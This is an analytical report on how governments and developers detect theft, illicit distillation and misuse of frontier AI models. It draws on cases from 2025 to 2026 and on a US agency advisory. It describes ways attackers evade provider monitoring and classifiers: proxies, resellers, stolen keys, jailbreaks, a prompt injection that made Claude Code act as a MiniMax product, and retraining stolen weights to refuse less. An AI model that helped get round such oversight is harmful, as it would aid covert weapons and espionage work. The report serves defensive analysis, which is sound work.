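# Intelligence collection on how adversaries use stolen or illicitly acquired AI models

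## Background: why a stolen model is hard to watch

Intelligence collection on stolen AI models is the effort by governments, AI developers and independent analysts to find out whether a rival holds a model it took without permission, and what the rival does with it. It borrows from counter-espionage, where investigators try to find out who took a secret, and from the monitoring of foreign weapons programmes, where analysts try to find out what somebody is building. It differs from both in how much the developer can see before the theft. While a developer runs a model on its own servers, its staff can see much of what users do there, sometimes more than an intelligence service could. Once somebody else has a copy, the developer can't see how that copy is used, and outsiders have to work from indirect traces.

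### What there is to steal

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants is a very long list of numbers, called *model weights*. To train a model, a developer passes huge quantities of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips and adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called *inference*. The weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) are worth stealing because training is slow and very expensive, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without training it.

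Ordinary customers never have access to the weights. They send requests to the provider's servers through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets programs communicate with each other, and receive the model's answers. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone may download and run these "open-weight" models. But the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private.

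A rival can also gain some of a model's capabilities without obtaining its weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely do this with their own models. It becomes a problem when a competitor does it covertly and against the provider's terms, as US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing in an advisory covered in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The student has its own weights and is not a copy of the teacher. Distillation matters here mainly because someone has to query the teacher, usually on the provider's own servers, where the provider may notice. In this report, *illicit acquisition* means theft of weights, prohibited distillation or unauthorised access to a running model.

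### An attacker on the provider's service

Suppose a laboratory wants to use an American provider's model from a country where the provider offers no service. Somebody has to open an account, which takes an email address and usually a means of payment. They connect from a network address, probably one rented in a permitted country, then send prompts and receive the model's answers. The provider can record each step, and the account, network and prompt records together make up its *provider telemetry*.

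Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how much a provider can learn this way. It describes cases that the company, which makes the Claude models, uncovered between December 2025 and August 2026. One concerns a researcher outside the United States who was working on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher had taken some care, connecting through a rented server in the US and registering with a privacy-minded email service under an automatically generated username. But the researcher also exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. From these, Anthropic's staff worked out the project's aim, the genetic changes it proposed and that it was not very far along. Labels on the data suggested that the research group probably had physical access to the virus. The staff could also judge how much Claude had contributed, which was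 mostly clerical help from two of the company's weaker models.

Anthropic learned all this about a foreign laboratory from its own logs. An intelligence service would need a source inside the laboratory or access to its computers to learn the same things.

Providers can use the same records to survey activity as well as to study single cases. Anthropic's team reviewed a month of activity that it linked to institutions of hostile states and counted about 35 research projects. Most were everyday civilian work, though some could also have served military ends. The company concludes that providers are gaining a view of real-world use that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". Anthropic has an interest in saying this, and nobody outside the company can check its account against the logs, but the detail in the cases makes the claim believable.

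A provider can also act on what it sees. Anthropic's staff can ban an account or demand proof of identity, and its classifiers (separate programs that screen requests) block some dangerous questions before the model answers them.

Even with all this, a provider cannot see everything. A single account may hide many people. Anthropic traced one grant application, for work on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, to an account that a reseller was using to relay requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Stolen credentials are a bigger problem because they make an intruder's traffic look like a paying client's. Criminals used one company's stolen API key for roughly three weeks. Some services also have "zero data retention" agreements, under which they do not store what customers send. Anthropic found a platform for life scientists, some of them at military institutions, that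 used such a service to hide its content. Investigators learned part of what they know about the platform from its developers' use of Claude through accounts outside that agreement. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

So the provider's monitoring has gaps, and determined attackers find them. But they have to query the provider's servers for every answer, and each query gives the provider another chance to catch them.

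### An attacker with its own copy

Now suppose that the same laboratory's government has stolen the weights. The theft is the only step that requires access to the developer's systems. Somebody, perhaps an employee or a person using an employee's credentials, copies a set of very large files. That may leave a trace in the developer's network logs, such as an odd transfer or a login at a strange hour. If the security staff miss it, the later steps will not leave another trace on their network.

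The thief then loads the files onto its own chips, along with software to run them. Prompts and answers now travel only between machines that the thief controls, so there is no account to ban and no payment card to trace. The classifiers are gone too, since they run on the provider's side and a thief has no reason to rebuild them. The thief can also train the model further, for instance to make it refuse fewer dangerous requests, without the developer learning of it.

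If the bird flu researcher had used a stolen model, Anthropic would not have known that the project existed, what stage it had reached or whether the model was helping. Governments would have learned less too, since Anthropic passes some of its findings to the authorities.

Hackers have already shown a small-scale version of this problem. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a suspected China-linked espionage group, which Google's analysts track as UNC6508, installed an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had already broken into. The model was free to download, so the group didn't have to steal it. But running it there let the hackers avoid some of the monitoring that comes with a commercial AI service, and made detection more dependent on the victim's own security controls.

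The example also shows that the activity moved to where someone else could see it. The owner of the hijacked machines might wonder about unexplained chip use or a larger bill. When a state runs stolen weights in its own data centre, there is no outside owner to notice, but an intelligence service could still observe the building, its electricity supply and the people who work there.

### Who else might see something

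When provider telemetry fails, most of the remaining options are traditional intelligence collection, which intelligence services classify by how they obtain the information. Four kinds of collection matter for a stolen model.

*Human intelligence* comes from people with access. An engineer at the rival laboratory may know that a new model arrived on a disk and was not trained there. This is very direct evidence, but such people are hard to recruit, and they can be mistaken or lying.

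*Signals intelligence* comes from intercepted communications and penetrated networks. Intercepted messages might show managers discussing where a model came from. An intelligence service that penetrated the right network might find the weight files and, if the developer cooperated, could compare them with the original.

States also have their own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals interception, which are known in arms control as *national technical means*. Satellite images can show a data centre's construction, cooling equipment and power lines, but not which model runs inside or whether its weights were stolen.

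*Open-source intelligence* draws on publicly or commercially available material and is unrelated to open-source software. Here that means research papers, purchase tenders, job advertisements, company registers and the outputs of any product the rival puts on sale. University researchers and journalists can do this work as well as governments can. A careful holder of stolen weights can limit what it reveals by choosing what to publish.

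Private security companies investigate break-ins for their clients and sometimes find the attackers' tools still in place. Much of the public evidence about hackers' use of AI comes from these discoveries.

### What is publicly known about stolen weights

As of late October 2026, there is no known public confirmation that any state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. A developer may not notice a theft, or may notice it and keep quiet. An intelligence service that learned of a theft from a source inside the rival's laboratory would have a strong reason not to disclose it, to protect that source.

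Most existing statements come from companies. In February 2026, Google said it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threats, the security industry's term for patient and usually state-backed hacking groups. It had, however, seen frequent distillation attempts by private companies and researchers around the world.

Google's tone had changed by 8 September, when it published the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026), the tracker found that both state-sponsored spies and extortion gangs had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of the year. The tracker's examples included UNC6508, this time for targeting AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America.

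In the coverage of this warning, "models" may or may not mean weights in a given case, and "targeted" does not mean "stolen". The analysts described hackers reaching beyond AI companies to hospitals, government bodies and others that use AI. The thefts in the coverage are from organisations of that sort, and none involves the weights of a frontier model. The warning gives some reason to think that spies now regard models as worth taking, but no reason to think that any spy has already succeeded in taking one from a leading laboratory.

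The court case people cite most often on this subject, that of former Google software engineer Leon (Linwei) Ding, did not concern weights either. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he took confidential information on Google's specialised AI chips and networking hardware, and on the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. A rival with this information could perhaps save years of engineering in building the machine that trains and runs a model, but would not have a working model.

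Ding began uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Reports of the total range from more than 500 files to more than 1,000, and prosecutors showed the jury evidence of over 2,000 pages. During that time he discussed a senior post at one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". According to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's identification card while he was in China promoting the company, so that he would seem to be at work.

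In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria held that the evidence could not show beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding "knew or intended", at the time of the copying, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret counts stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison.

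Prosecutors in this case had a named suspect, records of the uploads, company documents and an application to a Chinese government talent programme. They proved the theft but could not prove that the thief meant it for a state. An analyst who suspects a foreign government of running stolen weights will usually have much less evidence.

Governments sometimes act without waiting for that kind of proof. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, two months after the espionage counts against him failed. Ding is appealing the rest of his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

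Nearly all of this material is American and concerns China, partly because of where the leading models are and who has been caught trying to copy them, and partly because of who publishes. Anthropic and Google compete with some of the Chinese companies they accuse, and only they hold the records behind their accusations. Chinese, European or Gulf developers could also have their weights stolen, by an American intelligence service as easily as by anyone else, and they would have the same difficulty seeing how the stolen model was used.

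The thief doesn't have to be a state, either. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, describes a case from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, in which attackers took drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to release both unless it paid. The stolen model was not a frontier model, but the case shows a kind of holder that behaves differently from an intelligence service. Extortionists have to reveal what they have for the threat to work, so the victim learns of the theft at once. If they then quietly sell a copy, the victim may never find out who bought it.

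## Holding, running and using a stolen model

The extortionists who took a healthcare organisation's AI model only had to hold it and threaten to publish it, without running it. A government that stole a frontier model would probably want to do more with it. An analyst who learns that a rival "has" the model still has to establish separately whether the rival holds a copy, whether anyone is running it, and for what purpose.

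*Possession* means the rival holds a complete set of the model's weights in a form it can read. *Operation* means the rival loads those weights onto chips and runs the model to produce outputs. *Use* means the rival applies the model, or what it has learned from the model, to a task such as writing malware or sorting intercepted messages.

A state can hold a stolen model without running it, or run it without putting it to practical use. An intelligence service might steal weights because the chance came up, then leave them on a disk while officials argue over which laboratory should get them. A laboratory might run a stolen model for a month only to measure how far ahead its makers are, with no attack, weapon or product depending on it yet. When a state does put the model to use, it may be for one narrow task in one military unit, so a minister who hears that "the army uses the stolen model"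 could imagine much wider use.

Using a model also doesn't prove possession of it, since customers use models without holding copies. If a rival's hackers plainly had help from an American model, they may have rented access to it.

Any of these findings also needs a named holder and a date. "China has it" could mean one company or one bureau, and the difference matters when deciding how to respond. Model weights are very easy to copy, so even a source who watches an engineer delete them can't rule out another copy elsewhere.

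### Hard cases

Thieves who steal an encrypted file of a model's weights but not the key can't read the weights, so they don't yet possess the model. A collector should report the theft anyway, because the key is short enough to copy onto a scrap of paper, and stealing it would give the thieves a working model. If the developer's staff destroy every copy of the key before the thieves reach one, the stolen file should stay unreadable. Encrypting the developer's own copies of the model with a new key won't help, since the old key still opens the stolen file.

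The developer has more to worry about when the stolen weights are readable, even if the thief lacks the software to run them. A report on securing weights by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, lists only two things that the thief still needs: computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, cautioned in an interview that this doesn't always fully work and that the thief also needs some machine-learning skill (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). He called these needs "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. This case therefore counts as possession, though the thief could probably run the model before long.

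A thief may also hold an old *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved earlier in training, rather than the model on sale today. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from late 2026, puts China's best models about six and a half months behind American ones and notes that most Chinese companies let anyone download theirs. By that measure, an American checkpoint from a year ago would add little general ability to what a thief could get for free. But Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that if a model can help someone do something terrible, it makes no difference that its developer has a better one a few months later. That is right as long as no downloadable model offers the same help. Either way, the collector needs to find out which checkpoint the thief took.

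Thieves can also train stolen weights further, perhaps to teach the model military vocabulary. This changes many of the numbers in the file, so a simple comparison no longer matches it to the original, though a provenance test may still show the link. The thief can reasonably be said to still possess the stolen model, because the modified version started from it and keeps most of what the developer paid for. But the developer's knowledge of how the original behaves may no longer apply. A defender needs the modified version or its outputs to learn what it can do.

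A distilled model is different, because its maker may never have held the original model's weights. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, describes an example from Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The unit's researchers thought outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run inside closed military networks. They never possessed GPT-3.5 itself. OpenAI could at most have seen the requests for summaries, not what the Chinese model did afterwards.

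Militaries can use a foreign model without acquiring it illicitly. Pomfret and Pang report in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that six Chinese researchers built a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Llama 13B, whose weights Meta had made publicly available. Two of the researchers' three institutions belonged to the PLA's main research academy. Meta's terms forbid military use, but the company had few ways to enforce them once anyone could download the model. The complaint is therefore only about use, and the evidence of use is incomplete. The researchers reported test results, so somebody ran ChatBIT, but they didn't say whether anyone had put it into service.

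An analyst may not be able to tell from a model's files alone how the holder got them, because a leaked copy contains the same weights as an approved one. In 2023, for example, somebody leaked Meta's first Llama model, which Nevo said the company was already giving to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely".

### Stealing the method instead

A rival might also steal the method for training a model instead of its weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the earlier RAND work to this case in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They use "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They argue that stolen weights provide "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen insight doesn't give the thief a model but can improve every model the thief trains from then on.

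One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its training. A rival that had stolen the technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but it could have made each of its later language models more useful. Gains from such know-how accumulate quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

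A stolen insight is of little use to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though the thief could sell it to someone who has them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some insights are in some respects more valuable to a state than any single model. That seems right for a state that already trains large models, but not for one that can't.

Theft of a training technique can be harder to detect than theft of a model's weights. A spy can memorise a short insight or overhear it at a party, so there may be no large file transfer to notice. If the thief then trains a model from scratch, a provenance test for stolen weights won't detect the theft. Outsiders can sometimes infer a technique from a model's behaviour, but some training tricks leave no obvious sign, and the rival may have discovered the technique independently. The best evidence is therefore of the theft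 itself, such as copied documents, code, or an employee who talked. Prosecutors had such evidence against Leon Ding, whose uploads they could trace.

Stolen weights can reveal part of how a developer made a model. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that its author describes as hastily written, doubts that they reveal much beyond the architecture. An exception would be a model trained on its maker's internal documents, since a thief could try to extract secrets by questioning it. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the developer's methods too. Investigators who confirm the theft of either weights or methods should check whether the other was also stolen.

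### What a holder might do with the weights

Uses that reach people outside the holder's control are the easiest to notice. If a thief offered the model to the public or posted its weights online, the developer could test it, for example by entering a secret phrase that it had trained the model to respond to oddly. Banerjee thinks a state would make little money from a public service, because it would struggle to match the original company's prices, and that the theft would hurt it diplomatically. Hackers who believe that all models should be free might still release one.

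Selling the weights privately draws less attention, but it means more people know about the theft. Buyer and seller have to negotiate, move the files and arrange payment, and an intelligence service can look for each of these steps. The buyer may also be less careful than the thief. Banerjee guesses that a state might pay $100 million or more, but gives reasons to doubt this, including that free models are only months behind. There is no public sale to check the figure against.

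A cyberattack can leave evidence with the victim. Influence operations have to reach an audience, so social media companies and outside researchers can collect the posts. In both cases, detecting the operation is much easier than identifying which model the operators used, and determining whether they stole, rented or downloaded that model is harder still.

Weapons are harder to observe until somebody deploys them. Frontier models already took up terabytes of storage when RAND examined them, so a small drone would more likely carry a smaller model distilled from the stolen one than the stolen model itself. According to NDTV, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology described in 2024 how they used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that drones could analyse video and support targeting even after losing contact with their operators. NDTV did not report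 that the original model was American. An army that recovered such a drone could examine its memory, but it would find the distilled model and might learn little about the original.

When a military uses a model for desk work, it leaves no wreckage for outsiders to examine. If an officer uses a model to summarise reports on a closed network, the only people who can detect it may be colleagues, a human source among them, or an intelligence service with access to the network. Outsiders otherwise depend on what the military publishes. The Decoder's *Reuters: Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research* summarises a Reuters analysis of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement documents. Several of the PLA's procurement documents named DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. An officer can name a free domestic model in a tender without risk, but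 would have strong reason not to name a stolen American one. Searches of published documents will therefore find lawful use far more easily than use of stolen weights.

Even a published paper with named authors can leave doubt about who is using the model. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a Jamestown Foundation analysis, discusses what appears to be the same code-summary paper from Unit 96941. Reuters describes the unit as working on military intelligence and cyber warfare, but Cheung thinks it may belong to the PLA Rocket Force, because that force's unit numbers begin with 96.

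Some uses of a stolen model involve no one outside the organization that holds it. For example, engineers can study the architecture by reading the files, without running the model. The only public sign might be a similar design in a later paper, which would be weak evidence because researchers often arrive at similar designs independently.

A laboratory can also use a stolen model for AI research, including writing code and planning experiments. Banerjee sees this as the strongest reason to steal an unreleased model, because the thief would gain a research assistant that nobody can rent. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* says that a company using its own best model only internally can automate scarce research work while hidden from competitors and outside oversight. A thief using a stolen model internally would be hidden in the same way. The NSA, CISA and FBI report a similar use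 of a hosted model in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say that the Chinese company MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its internal software development. With stolen weights, MiniMax's engineers could have done similar work without sending anything outside the company.

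### Why producing training data is so hard to see

Distillation from a stolen model may be the hardest of these uses to observe. Engineers collect a large set of questions and have the stolen model answer them with its reasoning written out. They discard the bad answers and train their own model on the rest. Only the new model, which has its own name, architecture and weights, leaves the facility.

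Distilling a model through its provider's interface is harder than distilling a copy you run yourself. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Chinese companies spread their requests over several routes and used proxies to avoid detection. The agencies advise American developers to watch for suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers. A laboratory that runs the teacher model itself doesn't have to evade the provider's monitoring or worry about altered answers. It can query the model as often as its chips allow and record reasoning that a provider might hide from customers.

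The computing involved may also be too small to stand out. RAND estimated that inference in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A billion tokens would then cost less than $5,000. Newer models may cost much more to run, but even at a hundred times that price, a billion tokens would cost less than $500,000. The agencies say the named companies extracted billions of tokens in total. A laboratory that already owns thousands of chips could probably produce that many without a new building or an unusual electricity bill. Training the student model takes more computing, but the laboratory would be training models anyway.

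A state could keep benefiting from a stolen model after that model is out of date. Once its developers have used the stolen model to train a student model, they can improve the student, sell it and build military versions without using the stolen weights again. If the student resembles the American model, the developers can claim that they distilled it through an interface, or deny copying altogether. An analyst who has only the student's outputs will find it hard to prove that they used stolen weights.

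Distilling a stolen model may not be worth the risk of stealing it. Student models usually remain weaker than their teachers and acquire only some of their abilities. A company that can already distil a released model through proxies gains less from stealing its weights. The case for theft is strongest when the teacher is unreleased, when the provider has become good at blocking distillers, or when the questions are too secret to send abroad, as a state weapons laboratory's might well be.

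Public evidence will usually arrive too late to help. Cheung estimates that Chinese research of this kind is published one to two years after it is done, so the papers show the minimum that Chinese institutions can do now. If Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year, a paper describing work with a stolen model would probably appear after free models had caught up with the stolen one. A collector who wants to learn of such work while the stolen model still offers an advantage has to look for evidence closer to the people and machines involved.

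| Finding | Evidence that could supply it | What could mislead a collector |
|---|---|---|
| A rival holds a readable copy | Files from a penetrated network that match the developer's original; a source who handled them | The developer's logs may show that files left, but not who has them now |
| The copy is a particular checkpoint | A comparison with the developer's saved versions | A source may know only the model's public name |
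| The holder of an encrypted copy has the key | The developer's records of access to the key; intercepted messages between the holder's engineers | A thief may have copied the key without leaving a record |
| Somebody runs the model | Server records from a penetrated network; an engineer's account | Satellite images can show a working data centre, but not which model runs there |
| The holder has trained it further | The altered weights, or enough outputs for a provenance test | A cautious holder releases neither |
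| The holder trains its own models on the outputs | The training data itself; a source on the team that prepares it | A student of a rented teacher may look the same |
| Hackers use it in attacks | Victims' network records; tools left on hacked machines | A rented or downloaded model may have done the work |
| A military unit uses it | A source in the unit; intercepted communications; papers, patents and tenders | Publications appear late and seldom have reason to name a stolen model |
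| The holder has sold or shared it | Intercepted negotiations; payment records; outputs of a service the buyer runs | A seller may be bluffing |
| The rival took a training method without weights | Copied documents or code; upload records; a source among the staff | The rival may have discovered the method independently |

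## Copying through the interface: the campaigns named in 2026

Nobody has publicly documented a theft of frontier weights, but American companies and agencies have published much about distillation. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, the White House and three security agencies accused Chinese companies of covertly training models on the outputs of American ones. The distillers had to use services that American companies could monitor, so these campaigns show roughly how much collectors can learn in good conditions.

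### The accusations before September

Suspicion dates from January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers). Within days David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, claimed "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and OpenAI suggested the same. O'Brien and Chan (2025), in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?*, pointed out that neither had disclosed specific evidence. OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. In February 2026, OpenAI repeated its complaint about DeepSeek in a memo to Congress (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*).

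Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, which Washington had worried about for a year, therefore accounted for about 1 per cent of the traffic. Anthropic complained that the laboratories had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions, although Fortune (2026) described the alleged offence as a violation of "corporate law".

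The prompts gave Anthropic's staff some idea of what the laboratories wanted. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Repeated at scale, such requests produce worked examples for training a reasoning model. The accounts also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which yields the scores needed for reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model to favour the kinds of attempts that score well. In other requests, they asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders.

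To identify who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared network addresses, payment methods and request metadata (the technical details that accompany a prompt). It says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and checked the timing against the company's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A large group of supposedly separate accounts switching together suggests a single operator, though ordinary customers also like new models.

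Anthropic did not publish the metadata, so outsiders can't repeat the attribution. The company also has a policy interest in the result, because it supports American limits on chip exports to China. Critics cite Chinese progress as proof that those limits have failed, and Anthropic argues in the same post that distillation explains much of that progress.

The White House made the accusation official on 23 April, in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his description of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and the use of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules. According to PC Gamer, he wrote that the government "has information indicating" that the culprits were foreign entities, mostly based in China. That wording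 would fit intercepted messages and a briefing from Anthropic equally well. TechRadar reported that the State Department then sent a cable asking American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

### What the September advisory claims

The advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September went much further, describing millions of requests since at least late 2024 and listing, for each of the six companies, American models it had copied from. The details on Z.AI below come from Help Net Security. "Agentic" functions let a model carry out a task over many steps, usually with software tools.

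| Company | American models named | What the company sought | Chinese models it trained | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1; GPT-4, GPT-4o, "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano", GPT-5; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, writing, question answering, agentic functions | R1, V3 | Late 2024 to mid-2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, Opus 4.1, Fable 5; GPT-3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Image; Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 | Software engineering, mathematics, help with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Kimi K2 (from GPT-4o), Kimi K3 (from Claude Fable 5) | Since at least mid-2025 |
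| Alibaba | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image and character creation | Qwen family | Late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, Sonnet 4, Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Written-out reasoning, software engineering | M2 | Late 2025 |
| StepFun | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and 4.5; GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 (also its Codex version), GPT-5 Pro and Mini | Coding, agentic functions | Step 4 | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
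| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Written-out reasoning | Not specified by Help Net Security | By mid-2026 |

The agencies were more careful than some headlines about the Chinese state's role. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) blames the country, but the agencies accused companies. They wrote that the companies had acted "[l]ikely with Chinese government awareness" and, later in the document, "[l]ikely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". If the agencies used "likely" as American intelligence analysts define it, they meant a probability of roughly 55 to 80 per cent. A government can also be aware of something without ordering it, paying for it or receiving the results.

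### How the agencies could know

The advisory doesn't disclose its sources, so any account of them is inference. Much of it could have come from provider telemetry, which shows which model an account queries and includes prompts that suggest which skills the customer is after. Anthropic said in February that it was passing technical indicators to "relevant authorities", so parts of the advisory may repeat Anthropic's findings, and the two documents can't be counted as independent confirmation of each other.

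Some claims that sound like inside knowledge may also come from logs, such as the claim that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own programming and the agencies' claim that MiniMax tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. Claude Code sends material from the project it is working on to Anthropic's model, and the trick was a prompt injection, which is text meant to override a model's instructions. Anthropic could have seen both without a source inside MiniMax.

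A provider would probably find it much harder to learn what happened to the answers afterwards. Moonshot's engineers might have trained on them, thrown most of them away, or used them only to measure their own model against Claude. Yet the agencies say that Claude Fable 5 data went into Kimi K3 and GPT-4o data into Kimi K2. To match a batch of answers to a particular student model, the agencies would seem to need an employee's account, intercepted messages or files from the company's network. Tests on the finished Kimi models or timing, as with MiniMax's roadmap, might also have suggested the link.

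The agencies also describe "quality evaluation frameworks" that the companies use to check whether a provider has started to tamper with its answers. Those checks would run on the companies' own machines. A provider might notice the test questions, but the description reads more like information from a person or document inside the companies. The companies' gray-market resellers, known as "transfer stations", are easier to study because an investigator could pose as a customer.

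The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation forms the "core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development. This inference is weak because a count of tokens taken from Claude doesn't show what else went into a Chinese model. An analyst would need to know the whole training recipe to call distillation the core of it.

### The dates that don't fit

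The DeepSeek entry can't be right as written. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled the twelve listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) confirms, R1 in January 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, in February 2025, after both were out. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so DeepSeek could hardly have queried them by the middle of the year.

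Later versions explain part of the problem. DeepSeek kept both names in use, updating V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then releasing V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. If "V3" means the whole line, every model on the list could have contributed to some version of it, but the period would then have to end in late 2025, not mid-2025. The MiniMax entry has a similar timing problem. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so data from Gemini 3 Pro could only have improved a later version of M2.

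The most likely explanation is that somebody carelessly merged reports of several campaigns under one heading and one range of dates. Other errors also suggest careless editing. The agencies list Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana as separate models, though Nano Banana is Google's nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image. They also list GPT-4 Nano, a model OpenAI never sold, though it did sell GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-oss-20b shouldn't be on a list of illicitly copied models without some explanation, because OpenAI published its weights for anyone to download and use.

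The error doesn't mean the campaigns were invented, since Anthropic had described three of them, with different details, months before. But it does affect the claim that most people will take from the document, that DeepSeek built R1, released in January 2025, by copying American models. Of the twelve models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a small variant of GPT-4o were available in time, and none of those is a reasoning model. OpenAI was already selling a reasoning model, o1, but it isn't on the list. DeepSeek may well have distilled o1 or something else before R1 came out, but the advisory doesn't provide the evidence for that.

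The document carries the label "Ver 1.0", and no correction had come to light by 10 September, two days after its release.

### Replies from China, and how much distillation explains

The Chinese embassy in Washington had called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Beijing replied to the advisory within a day. The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington suppressed Chinese companies on this pretext. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the AP's questions.

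The Commerce Ministry also said that distillation is common practice, including among American companies, and that the accusations showed "double standards". This is slightly at odds with calling them "groundless", since it defends conduct that the ministry says there is no evidence of. The point is still reasonable. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output in training its models, as Engadget noted, and xAI's Grok is among the models that the agencies present as targets. The ministry didn't address the use of false accounts and proxies, which an American company doesn't need if it distils its own model or one whose licence permits it.

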